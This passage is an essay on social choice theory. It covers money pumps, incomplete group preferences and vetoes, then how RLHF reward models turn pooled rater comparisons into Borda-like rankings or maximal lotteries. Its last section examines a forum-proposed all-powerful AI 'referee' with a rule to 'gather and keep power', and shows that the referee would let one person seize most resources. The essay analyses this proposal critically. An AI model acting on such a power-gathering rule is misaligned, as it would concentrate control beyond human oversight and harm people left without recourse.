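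We can see the trouble with ties by adding chance. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic money pump applies only to cycles and misses other failures of transitivity. Gustafsson found a way to extend it with lotteries, which *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out. Suppose the council can let a die choose the outcome under any of three plans:

| Roll | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
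|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A-minus | B |
| 3 or 4 | A-minus | B | A |
| 5 or 6 | B | A | A-minus |

It seems reasonable to prefer one plan to another if it is at least as good on every roll and strictly better on some. If B ties with both A and A-minus, the council must then prefer Plan 1 to Plan 2, because Plan 1 is better on a 1 or 2 and ties otherwise. For the same reason, it must prefer Plan 2 to Plan 3 and Plan 3 to Plan 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a trader can exploit the council as the dean exploited the academic.

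With gaps, the principle about rolls doesn't apply, because no plan is at least as good as another on every roll. Farah and Gus are also indifferent among the plans, since each plan gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. The cycle comes entirely from treating their disagreement as a tie.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks hard choices such as Raz's can involve a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". This relation may describe how one person sees the two careers. It doesn't seem necessary in the council's case, because the members' disagreement already explains why the council ranks neither field above the other.

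A list of utility functions, one for each member, can represent a gap that a single function can't. If each member gives 3 to their best option, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the worst, A gets 2 from Farah and 3 from Gus, A-minus gets 1 and 2, and B gets 3 and 1. One option is better than another if both members give it a higher number. Only the order of each member's numbers matters, so nobody has to compare Farah's points with Gus's. A person who is torn between two ways of ranking the options can have preferences of the same form. Rabinowicz uses this model to discuss whether someone can exploit gaps, and the two rankings in his example are the same as Farah's and Gus's.

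### From A to B to A-minus

A veto stops the council from ranking B above A, but the town still has to pick one of the two fields. Suppose the members take turns as chair, and the chair decides whenever they disagree. In March, Farah swaps the river field for the school field. In April, Gus swaps it back, at a cost of $10,000. The town now has A-minus, although both members would rather have kept A.

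Nobody had to make either swap, so this scheme takes the council's money less reliably than a pump that uses a cycle. A trader who hopes for the $10,000 may merely exchange one field for another. If Farah knows in March that Gus will swap the field back, she will keep the river field, because she prefers A to A-minus.

Rabinowicz thinks that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is acceptable. Farah's ranking supports the March swap and Gus's supports the April one, but neither supports both. Gustafsson replies that criticizing the series doesn't help the agent unless it gives a reason to avoid a particular choice. He thinks the council should refuse the first swap, because that swap might lead to something worse than A and can't lead to anything the council prefers to A.

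But Gustafsson shows that this kind of caution can be exploited too. Suppose that even $20,000 wouldn't change either member's mind about the fields, and that a trader makes the council up to four offers:

| Offer | If the council accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | River field, $10,000 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | River field, $20,000 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | School field | Offer 4 |
| 4 | School field, $10,000 poorer | River field, nothing paid |

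We can work backwards again from offer 4, which the council might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the school field and $10,000 less, and couldn't bring it anything it prefers to the school field, so a cautious council accepts offer 3. It might accept or refuse offer 2. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost it $20,000, so it pays $10,000 to keep a field it already owned.

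Farah and Gus have good reason to reject this kind of caution. If the council refuses offer 1, it may get the school field, and Farah may think that chance is well worth the risk of losing another $10,000. Gus may want to refuse offer 3 because the town might then keep the river field for free. Gustafsson's argument gives these chances no weight because the council as a whole doesn't prefer either field, even though each member does.

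The council can also protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already passed up. After giving up A for B, it may not accept A-minus, though it may still take A back for free. This rule also protects it against the four offers. If the council refuses to pay $10,000 at offer 1, it may not pay $20,000 at offer 2. If it refuses the school field at offer 3, it may not take the same field and lose $10,000 at offer 4. It will end up with one of the two fields and all its money, so it has no reason to buy protection at the start.

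The rule makes the council's choices depend on the past. A town that inherited the school field could trade it for A-minus, but a town that gave up A to get the field couldn't, even though both have the same options and preferences. Gustafsson would say that by April the chance to keep A is gone, and that only the options still open should affect the choice.

One reply is that the council's preferences among the open options don't settle the choice, so it has to use something else, and its past choices seem no worse a guide than a coin toss. The rule also never makes the council take a worse option. Anything worse than A-minus is also worse than A, so whenever the rule forbids A-minus, it forbids anything worse than A-minus too. Gustafsson accepts that a similar policy, keeping to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, doesn't require anyone to act against their preferences. But he sees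 nothing irrational in abandoning the plan. He argues that the first swap is irrational if it could lead to a loss through later choices that are not irrational, however sure you are that you won't make those choices.

That seems too strict. To defend gaps, we need only show that a rational agent can have them without losing money, and a council can avoid losses by putting the rule in its standing orders and checking the minutes. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about AI agents, also disputes Gustafsson's conclusion, arguing that money pumps depend on an assumption that is "both crucial to money-pump arguments and likely false".

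Another worry is that the rule fills the gaps in the council's ranking without anyone noticing. Once the council has traded A for B, it acts as if B were better than A-minus, and an observer could explain its behaviour with a complete ranking. But if it had started with B and traded it for A, the observer would have found a different ranking. The rule makes the council's choices consistent without deciding in advance which member is right about the fields.

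### The advantage of being there first

The simplest protection is to keep whatever the town already has unless both members want a change. The council then can't lose money through a series of swaps, because every change has to be an improvement for both members. But two towns with identical councils will keep different fields forever if one starts with the river field and the other with the school field. Arrow wanted transitivity so that a group's final choice wouldn't depend on the path it took, but under this rule the choice depends on where the group started.

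Giving every member a veto can protect very unfair arrangements. Suppose Alan, Betty and Chico each have a veto over how to divide $90, and Alan starts with all of it. Any other division would take money from Alan, so he can block it. He could do the same in a group of a thousand, even if the other 999 were starving.

Larger groups also agree less often. If each member is equally likely to prefer either of two options, two members agree half the time, but ten agree only one time in 512. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible, and Blair and Pollak found a similar one for rules that forbid only cycles. Members can sometimes reach agreement by bargaining. Farah might support a project that Gus wants in return for the school field, and both may prefer the package to what the town has now. But a veto also lets a member hold out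 for a better deal, and the member who is happiest with how things are can hold out longest.

Sen proposed another way to fill some of the gaps, which he called partial comparability. Instead of choosing one exchange rate between people's utilities, we can use a range of reasonable rates and rank X above Y if it has the higher total at every rate in the range. Consider Dev and Emil again. The new drug is worth 1 to whichever patient gets it, and the older medicine is worth 0.7 to Dev and 0.4 to Emil. Suppose the planner is sure only that one of Emil's units counts for somewhere between 0.8 and 1.1 of Dev's:

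| One of Emil's units counts for | New drug for Dev | New drug for Emil | Older medicine for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | **1.02** |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | **1.14** |

The older medicine has the highest total at every rate in the range, so she can choose it without settling on an exact rate. Giving the new drug to Dev and giving it to Emil remain unranked, because the first has the higher total at some rates and the second at others. If she allows every positive rate, she can rank two treatments only when neither patient objects, so each patient in effect has a veto. If she narrows the range to a single rate, she can rank every pair of treatments, but she is adding up utilities again.

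## Language models trained on pooled human ratings

The council could leave two fields unranked because the town already had one of them. Companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give every possible answer a number instead. To get the numbers, they have people compare the model's answers two at a time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that turning these comparisons into numbers combines the raters' preferences, even though the method treats disagreement among raters as error about a shared truth.

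The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt and two answers to it, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score, its reward.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before.

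The second step normally uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers *y* and *z* have rewards *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), the formula predicts that a rater will prefer *y* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The engineers choose the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

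### Why rewards follow Borda scores

An answer's Borda score is its average share of support against the other answers. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often, that we know the exact share *p*(*y*, *z*) who prefer *y* to *z*, and that the reward model can give each answer any reward at all. Then it ranks the answers by their Borda scores. Here is the proof:

1. Each pair adds *p*(*y*, *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) + *p*(*z*, *y*) log σ(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*)) to the total that the fit maximizes.
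2. If we raise *r*(*y*) slightly, this term changes at the rate *p*(*y*, *z*) − σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), which is the actual share minus the predicted share.
3. At the best fit, these rates add up to zero over all of *y*'s opponents. The average share that the formula predicts for *y* therefore equals its actual average share, which is its Borda score.
4. If we count each answer as tying with itself, the predicted total for *y* is the sum of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over all the answers *z*. This is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

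The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the equality in the third step in 1929, when he was working out how to score tournaments.

A real reward model cannot set each score independently, because one network scores the answers to every prompt and changing one score also changes others. Suppose a reward model's only input is an answer's length, and its scores must rise or fall steadily with length. Every rater prefers a medium answer to a long one, and a long one to a short one. Two of the three comparisons favour the longer answer, so the best fit rewards length and ranks the long answer above the medium one, contrary to every rater's preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ge and others that the standard ways of fitting a reward can fail in this way whenever the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Later work extended the result to more flexible rewards.

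### A cycle among three answers

Suppose that 40% of raters rank three answers to the same prompt in the order a, b, c, while 35% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 25% rank them c, a, b. The majorities form a cycle, since 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a.

The Borda score of a is the average of 65 and 40, which is 52.5. For b it is the average of 35 and 75, which is 55, and for c the average of 25 and 60, which is 42.5. So b gets the highest reward, although 65% of the raters prefer a to b. If we fix the reward of c at 0, the best fit gives 0.27 to a and 0.34 to b. These rewards predict the raters' choices badly:

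| | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a to b | 65% | 48% |
| Prefer b to c | 75% | 58% |
| Prefer c to a | 60% | 43% |

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* why no other rewards could match all three shares. To predict the shares exactly, a would have to lead b by 0.62 points, b would have to lead c by 1.10, and c would have to lead a by 0.41. These leads add up to 2.12, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the same reward it started from.

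The last training step can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>*kr*</sup>, where *r* is the reward and *k* is how strongly the engineers make training favour high-reward answers, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the language model initially gave the three answers equally often, a *k* of 10 would make it give b 65% of the time, a 33% and c 2%. With a *k* of 100, it would give b more than 99% of the time.

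Borda scores can also override a majority when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins six, so the reward model scores red higher even though a majority prefers blue. If green were not an option, blue would score higher.

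Language models make this dependence on the other options worse, because they can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of b to our three answers, and the raters split evenly between b and the paraphrase. Then b's score falls to 53.3 because b only ties with the paraphrase, while a's score rises to 56.7 because a beats both versions. This puts a in first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

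### Splitting off the cycle

Hodge decomposition splits any set of majority margins into a ranked part, which comes from giving each answer a score, and a cyclic part, in which every answer's wins and losses cancel out. In 2020, some people interested in AI proposed using it to make inconsistent preferences consistent by keeping the ranked part and discarding the cyclic part.

When every pair has a margin, the score is an answer's average margin, with a margin of zero against itself. In our example, a beats b by 30 percentage points and loses to c by 20, so its score is (30 − 20 + 0)/3 = 3.3. In the same way, b gets 6.7 and c gets −10. The ranked part of each margin is the difference between two scores, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

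| | Margin | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| b over c | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| c over a | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

If we discard the last column, we get b first, a second and c third, which is also the Borda order. The orders match because an answer's margin over an opponent is twice its share of support minus 100, so the answer with the higher average share also has the higher average margin. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) identifies the scores with the Borda count when every pair has the same weight. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) explains that the same least-squares method also works when some pairs have no votes or more votes than others.

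The ranked part is the best fit to the original margins that any set of scores can give, measured by squared differences, but the fit can still be poor. In this example, the cyclic part makes up 88% of the sum of the squared margins, so discarding it loses most of what the raters expressed.

Other ways of removing a cycle can give different winners. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by niplav, explores changing as few preferences as possible. With the three majorities here, reversing any one removes the cycle, so three rankings tie for the smallest change, each with a different winner. In niplav's random tests, the average number of tied rankings grew from about 4 with three options to about 21 with five.

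We could break the tie by dropping the smallest majority, as the margin-based rules did in Ward 2, which would put a first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) build a reward model along similar lines in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They drop some majority comparisons to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one, and then try to make the model agree with the rest. On a dataset with separate labels for each rater, the model contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a standard Bradley-Terry model with the same features.

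These methods all turn the raters' cycle into a consistent ranking, but they differ on whether a or b comes first. Making the preferences consistent therefore requires choosing a voting rule, and with Hodge decomposition that rule is Borda's.

### Keeping the cycle

A maximal lottery is a random choice among the options that no other option or lottery beats on average majority margin. For our three answers, it gives a with probability 50%, b with 20% and c with 30%. We can check it against each answer by multiplying these probabilities by the margins:

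| Opponent | When the lottery gives a | When it gives b | When it gives c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 × −30 = −6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0 | 0.3 × −50 = −15 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 × −20 = −10 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with each answer, so it also ties with any mixture of them. When one answer beats all the others, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so it would choose blue in the example with the five people.

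Maura-Rivero and colleagues think language models should imitate this lottery. They expect random variation in training to give one option a slightly higher reward when Borda scores tie, as in a perfectly balanced cycle like the friends' snacks. The tuned model would then favour that option, even though the raters supported it no more than the others.

Training can approximate the maximal lottery without calculating it directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, engineers train a model that takes two answers together and predicts which one raters would prefer. The language model then plays against versions of itself by writing competing answers, and training raises the probability of answers that win more often. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and without the penalty for drifting from the original model, the equilibrium of this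 game is the maximal lottery.

In our example, suppose the language model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. At first b does best against this mixture, so it becomes more common. Once b is common enough, a does better because it beats b, and once a is common, c starts to gain. The model can keep cycling this way, which is why some of the mathematical guarantees concern the average of all the versions that training produces.

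*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with ordinary rewards. To compare two answers, its preference model adds the difference between the answers' rewards to a cyclic term. The simplest cyclic term places each answer on a circle and favours it over any answer less than half a turn ahead. If b is a third of a turn ahead of a, and c is a third of a turn ahead of b, the term favours a over b, b over c and c over a.

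An earlier model used only cyclic terms of this kind, and it couldn't always represent an answer that beats everything in a cycle. A single circle has no place for such an answer, because a, b and c surround every point and can't all lie ahead of it. Adding more circles helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed number of circles still fails for some cycles. A model with a separate reward term can represent the dominant answer by giving it a very high reward.

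They also change the weights during training. With the setting they mainly use, the first round doubles the weight on rewards and ignores the cyclic term. Both weights then move gradually towards 1, and by the third round they are 1.58 and 0.42. The tests compared three preference models:

| Test | Rewards only | Cyclic terms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of four answers, 2-billion-parameter model | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
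| The same, 8-billion-parameter model | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Win rate on difficult prompts after tuning a language model | 40.9% | 42.1% | 46.8% |

The gains in the first two rows are small. In one version, removing the design's limit on the size of the cyclic term raised the larger model's score by almost 0.6 points, compared with the 0.85-point gain in the second row. Huang and colleagues also emphasize results on questions with several equally good answers, but the percentages fit a test of 102 questions, which would mean their method got only one more right than the best alternative on each model.

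The last row shows a bigger difference, which also includes the effect of the changing weights. But another language model judged those answers, and the training had given the cyclic term less than half its full weight. Huang and colleagues found that the cyclic term had probably absorbed some ordinary ranking information too. Their design may well be better, but these results don't show that this is because human raters have cyclic preferences. The clearest test of cycles used synthetic data that they had built to contain them.

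### Disagreement or noise?

How much this matters in practice depends on how often raters' majority preferences form cycles, and there is little evidence on this. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each rater is equally likely to have any ranking, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three raters and three answers, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) contain a cycle. But real raters probably agree more than this assumes, as voters do in public elections, where cycles among the top candidates are rare. A cycle among hundreds of answers also doesn't matter much if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others.

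*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found a much higher rate, with at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known knowledge test. Its "voters" were measurements of language models, such as accuracy, speed and length of output. It searched every set of three measurements and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle among three models. The result shows that cycles are easy to find when we look for them among very different measurements, but it is weak evidence about people.

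Dong and colleagues measured how much predictive accuracy a reward model loses because no single score fits pooled human preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. The loss grew as they gave the model more detailed descriptions of the items. If two answers have the same description, the model has to give them the same reward, which can hide a cycle that more detailed descriptions would reveal. The added detail also carried information that improved the predictions, and the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

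Scores can fail to fit the ratings even when there is no cycle. If 60% of raters prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the Bradley-Terry formula requires 69% to prefer a to c. If only 60% do, no scores fit, yet the majorities are transitive. The loss that Dong and colleagues measured therefore doesn't count cycles. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report how often majorities of raters cycle over chatbots' answers.

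Even a measured cycle might be due to chance. Suppose three answers are equally good and a different person judges each pair by guessing. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of such sets of three will look cyclic, although nobody has a cyclic view or even disagrees with anyone. In our example, the 60% majority for c over a would be only two standard errors above an even split if 100 people had compared them, and less than one if ten had.

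Disagreement can produce the same pattern, as it did with the friends' snacks. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives a matching example with three raters. To tell which explanation is right, we could ask the same people about all three pairs, then ask them again later. If each person's answers are transitive and stable, the cycle comes from disagreement. More raters would also help, because a cycle caused by guessing will tend to fade, while one caused by disagreement will become clearer.

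The distinction is less sharp when one rater has several points of view. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies language models' own repeated choices. A model that switches between consistent orderings can look cyclic when we pool its choices. The same might be true of a person who judges answers sometimes by their accuracy and sometimes by their warmth, and calling all of that variation error would be misleading.

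If a cycle comes from raters guessing, it makes sense to smooth it into a single ranking, and a lottery would randomize over answers for no good reason. If it comes from raters disagreeing, a single ranking favors some raters' preferences over others' in a way they never agreed on, and the ranking doesn't show this. The reward model is trained only on the pooled comparisons, so it treats both cases the same way.

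### What comparisons leave out

A supporter of summed utilities might defend the Borda order as a rough estimate of which answer people value most on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how inaccurate this estimate can be. They assume that each rater values every answer between 0 and 1, and prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(β × gap), where σ is the logistic function, the gap is how much more the rater values *y*, and β measures how closely choices follow values. When β is 5, a rater picks the answer they value more 99% of the time if the gap is 1, but 73% of the time if the gap is 0.2.

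They then divide the highest average value that any choice of answers could achieve by the average that a method achieves in the worst case. The result is the method's distortion. If each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>) in some cases. When β is 5, this bound is 2.53, so even the best method can end up with only 39% of the highest attainable average.

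Maximal lotteries match this limit. When β is large, Borda's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the limit, and could be as high as some multiple of β². The difference can be much greater once training includes the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of ordinary reward training can grow exponentially with β, and is unbounded under some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

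So a method that never adds up utilities gives a better guarantee about their sum than Borda, which resembles adding them. But these guarantees are for the worst case, and Borda may do better on typical data. They also assume that everyone's utilities lie on one scale from 0 to 1, which already involves comparing utilities between people.

As with the Ward 2 ballots, the same percentages can come from people with very different intensities. Here are two groups, with β at 5, in which 55% of all comparisons favour *y* over *z*:

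| | How much more they value *y* than *z* | How often they choose *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: everyone | 0.04 | 55% |
| Group 2: three quarters | 0.20 | 73% |
| Group 2: one quarter | −1.00 | 1% |

In Group 1, *y* is better on average by 0.04. In Group 2, *z* is better on average by 0.10 because a minority strongly prefers it. Someone who sees only one choice per rater can't tell the groups apart, however many raters there are.

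Asking each person more questions would help. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the kinds of raters, and that the time people take to choose carries some information about how much they care. But this approach treats decisiveness as a sign of strong preferences, and a careful rater may choose consistently even when little is at stake.

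Answering at random has its own drawbacks. In our example, 30% of users would get c, although three quarters of the raters prefer b to c. Two people who ask the same question might get different answers for no reason that either could accept. If we knew everyone's utilities, no lottery could have a higher average utility than the best single answer, so a lottery is useful only as a hedge when we don't know them.

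Maximal lotteries can also respond strangely to changes of opinion. Suppose that 10% of the raters switch from the ranking c, a, b to b, c, a, moving b from last place to first and a from second place to last. The margins become 10 for a over b, 70 for b over c and 20 for c over a, and the new lottery is 70% a, 20% b and 10% c. The probability of b hasn't changed, while a, which those raters now like least, has become much more likely. This happens because each answer's probability in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two. By contrast, the Borda score of b rises from 55 to 65.

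Unlike a city filling a council seat, a language model can give each user a different answer, so for many prompts nobody needs to choose one answer or one lottery for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that fit several reward models to different groups of raters, show a user several answers side by side, or learn an individual's preferences from a handful of choices. They also note the worry that personalized answers will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Some answers also affect people other than the user. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock, giving each user the answer they prefer doesn't protect a neighbour whose lock might be picked.

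## A proposed AI referee that respects majority cycles

A chatbot can give each user a different answer, but an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world would change it for everyone, so it would need some criterion for which states of the world are better. One way to provide it is to combine everyone's preferences into a single utility function.

In 2020 Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, suggested how to do this when the preferences are inconsistent. He drew preferences as arrows on a map of possible states, each pointing towards what someone would rather have. In one example, a driver prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Her arrows run in a circle, so they can't all point uphill on any landscape. Aird proposed removing the circular part, much as Hodge decomposition does with majority margins, and using what remained to guide an AI. He meant the method for any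 agent, including a community or humanity as a whole. niplav later proposed a similar approach, apparently without having seen Aird's.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that we should try to understand how a group's cycles could be reasonable instead of removing them. As an illustration, the commenter imagined an almost all-powerful AI that acts as a "democratic referee" under roughly these rules:

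0. When comparing two states of the world, count the preferences of everyone who exists in either.
1. If the present state is Pareto-dominated, move towards one that isn't.
2. If someone tries to change the world from A to B, and neither Pareto-dominates the other, block the change if and only if a majority prefers A to B and there is no third state C such that a majority prefers B to C and a majority prefers C to A.
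3. Gather and keep power, as far as rules 1 and 2 allow.

The commenter proposed the referee to show that there may be something useful between an AI that maximizes summed utilities and a machine with no aims at all. The commenter didn't offer it as a moral ideal, and doubted that one AI would ever dominate the world.

### Why not a single utility function?

The commenter's main worry was that once people have built something much stronger than themselves to maximize a utility function, they no longer decide what happens. Even if they chose the function by a fair vote, no later vote would matter much.

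Aird replied that a utility function can be complex, reflecting many values and the ways they interact. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the function still has to produce a single number, which fixes exactly how many times more a five-year-old's life is worth than an eighty-year-old's.

NICE publishes figures of roughly this kind, but the British government can change the threshold. The commenter's objection is much stronger when nobody can revise the numbers.

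### What the referee would block

Under the second rule, the referee blocks a change from A to B exactly when A covers B, in the sense introduced earlier. In Ward 2, it would let any of the three leading candidates replace another, because they formed a cycle. It would stop Anderson or Gaskin from replacing any of the three, because all three beat both Anderson and Gaskin, and neither of those two had beaten anyone who could close a cycle. That seems a sensible reading of the ballots.

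If no majority vote is tied, covering is transitive. In that case, A covers B when A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. Now suppose that A covers B and B covers C:

1. B beats C, and A beats everything that B beats, so A beats C.
2. B beats everything that C beats, so A does too.
3. Therefore A covers C.

The proof needs only a winner for each pair, so it works even though rule 0 lets different people vote on different pairs.

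So the referee acts on an incomplete ordering rather than on a cycle. This ordering leaves the options in a cycle unranked unless one covers another. The commenter called for "weak orderings" in place of utility functions, but a weak order can't leave options unranked. Among the committee's four divisions of the $90, for example, equal shares cover ($5, $0, $10), while ($35, $35, $0) is unranked against both. If we treated the unranked pairs as ties, we would have the same trouble as Farah and Gus's council.

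Tied votes can spoil the result. Suppose four people rank four options in the orders wxyz, xyzw, yzwx and zwxy. Then w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w, each by three votes to one, while w ties with y and x ties with z. No three options form a cycle, so each winner covers the option it beats, and the referee's own ranking is a cycle.

### Taking the $90

The commenter claimed that the referee would leave an existing tyrant's wealth alone but wouldn't let anyone become a tyrant in the first place. The thread contains no worked example, so we can test the claim ourselves on Alan, Betty and Chico, who start with $30 each and care only about their own money. Here are three ways for Alan to take some or all of the rest:

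| Alan, Betty, Chico | Does a majority prefer equal shares? | Third division that closes a cycle | Referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90, $0, $0 | yes, Betty and Chico | none | blocks |
| $88, $1, $1 | yes, Betty and Chico | $45, $45, $0 | allows |
| $60, $0, $30 | no, only Betty | not needed | allows |

In the first row, Betty and Chico get nothing, so no majority prefers ($90, $0, $0) to any other division. In the second row, Alan and Chico prefer ($88, $1, $1) to ($45, $45, $0), Alan and Betty prefer ($45, $45, $0) to equal shares, and Betty and Chico prefer equal shares to ($88, $1, $1). Because these preferences form a cycle, the referee doesn't intervene, and Alan takes $88 of the $90.

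Cases like the second row are common. If we divide the $90 in whole dollars, there are 4,185 alternatives to equal shares, and the referee blocks only the three that give everything to one person. Whenever Alan takes from both of the others but leaves one of them at least a dollar, we can complete a majority cycle with a third division that gives that person nothing, Alan $31 and the other person $59.

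Adding more voters doesn't help much. In a town of 101 people with $30 each, Alan could take $2,980 of the total $3,030, leaving a dollar each to 50 of his neighbours and nothing to the other 50. All 100 would object. But Alan and the 50 who get a dollar would prefer this to a division in which those 50 get nothing and the other 51 people, including Alan, share the money equally. The 51 who share the money would prefer that division to the original one, so the referee would let Alan go ahead.

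Alan can even get the whole $90 in two moves. He first takes Betty's $30. Chico doesn't mind, so the vote is one to one and no majority prefers the status quo. Alan then takes Chico's $30, and the vote is again one to one because Betty has nothing left to lose. The referee allows both moves, although it would have blocked them as a single move. If Chico cared about Betty, he would vote against the first move, but the referee might still find a third state that closes a cycle.

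Betty and Chico both prefer equal shares to ($88, $1, $1), so the referee wouldn't stop this majority from taking its money back, but it wouldn't help them either. Rulers in the past needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, but a ruler with obedient AI systems might not need anyone's cooperation.

The referee also wouldn't stop the trader who sold the three friends their own cherries for thirty cents, because a majority wanted each trade. Rule 1 doesn't apply afterwards, since returning the thirty cents would make the trader worse off.

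Most of this trouble comes from the third state, which nobody has to want, propose or be able to bring about. If we also count states in which Chico owes a dollar, the referee allows even ($90, $0, $0) in one move, because Alan and Chico prefer it to a state in which Alan and Betty have $45 each and Chico is in debt.

We could require the third state to be a live option, which would make the referee work more as it does in Ward 2. But someone would have to list the live options, and that person could free Alan to act by adding ($45, $45, $0), much as the committee's agenda setter steered the votes.

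### Majorities and minorities

The commenter accepted that the referee would protect Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's 1973 story whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Some citizens walk away when they learn about the child. As long as they are a minority, the referee would stop them from changing the city.

That is right if there are only two possible states, as in the story. In the example with the $90, however, the referee doesn't reliably protect a comfortable majority. Suppose Alan and Betty have $45 each and Chico has nothing. Alan and Betty would vote against a return to equal shares, but ($60, $10, $20) completes a cycle, because Alan and Chico prefer it to the current split, and Betty and Chico prefer equal shares to it. The referee would let Chico have his $30, for the same reason that it let Alan take $88.

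Rule 0 creates a different problem for minorities, because it gives a vote to people who don't exist yet. Someone might propose to ruin the lives of a town's 101 residents and create 102 newcomers whose lives are barely better than never having been born. If the newcomers would rather exist, they win by 102 votes to 101. The commenter also mentioned this danger, and concluded that majority rule shouldn't be a basic moral principle. That left the weaker claim that it may sometimes be better to live with a group's cycles than to convert everything into utilities and add them up.

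### Who gets the $100?

Another participant in the discussion asked what the AI should do if it found $100 on the ground. Giving it to either Alice or Bob would be a Pareto improvement, so the AI should act under the first rule, but the rule doesn't determine who gets the money. A vote between the two would be tied. With three people, the possible divisions form majority cycles, as the committee's did.

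The participant argued that the AI must therefore weigh Alice's utility against Bob's, and that these weights contain the same information as a utility function for the group. This claim is a little too strong. The AI could split the money equally, toss a coin or ask Alice and Bob to agree, all without measuring their utilities on a common scale. After a decision, we can often find weights that would have justified it, but they may change from one decision to the next. Only an AI that also met Harsanyi's premises would have to use the same weights for every decision.

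Still, the objection identifies a serious gap in the proposal. A very powerful AI might be able to acquire far more resources than people could ever obtain for themselves. How it distributed them would then determine most of the future, whether or not anyone called its method a utility function. The commenter answered that people should decide such questions "democratically", but deliberately left the meaning of that word open.

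The first rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If Bob would rather leave the $100 on the ground than see Alice get it, giving it to her isn't a Pareto improvement. Among billions of people, somebody will object to almost anything an AI could do, even if it doesn't affect them. Critics of related proposals argue that this may leave no Pareto improvements.

If we told the referee to ignore preferences about other people's lives, it would ignore spite, but also Chico's sympathy for Betty, which might have stopped Alan from robbing them one at a time. To count sympathy and ignore spite, the referee would need a moral judgment that it can't get from counting votes.

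### Could a utility function respect people's choices?

A participant in the thread also argued that we lose very little by requiring consistency. If some outcome would be acceptable, we can put it at the top of a ranking, and an all-powerful AI with that ranking will bring it about. The participant asked how an inconsistent system could do better.

The commenter replied that a consistent system has to answer every question about which of two outcomes is better, including ones we can't answer. If its ranking were correct, maximizing it would be at least as good as anything the referee could achieve, but if the ranking were wrong, a referee that left more choices to other people might do much less damage. The other side then asked whether the ranking could include the value of other people's power.

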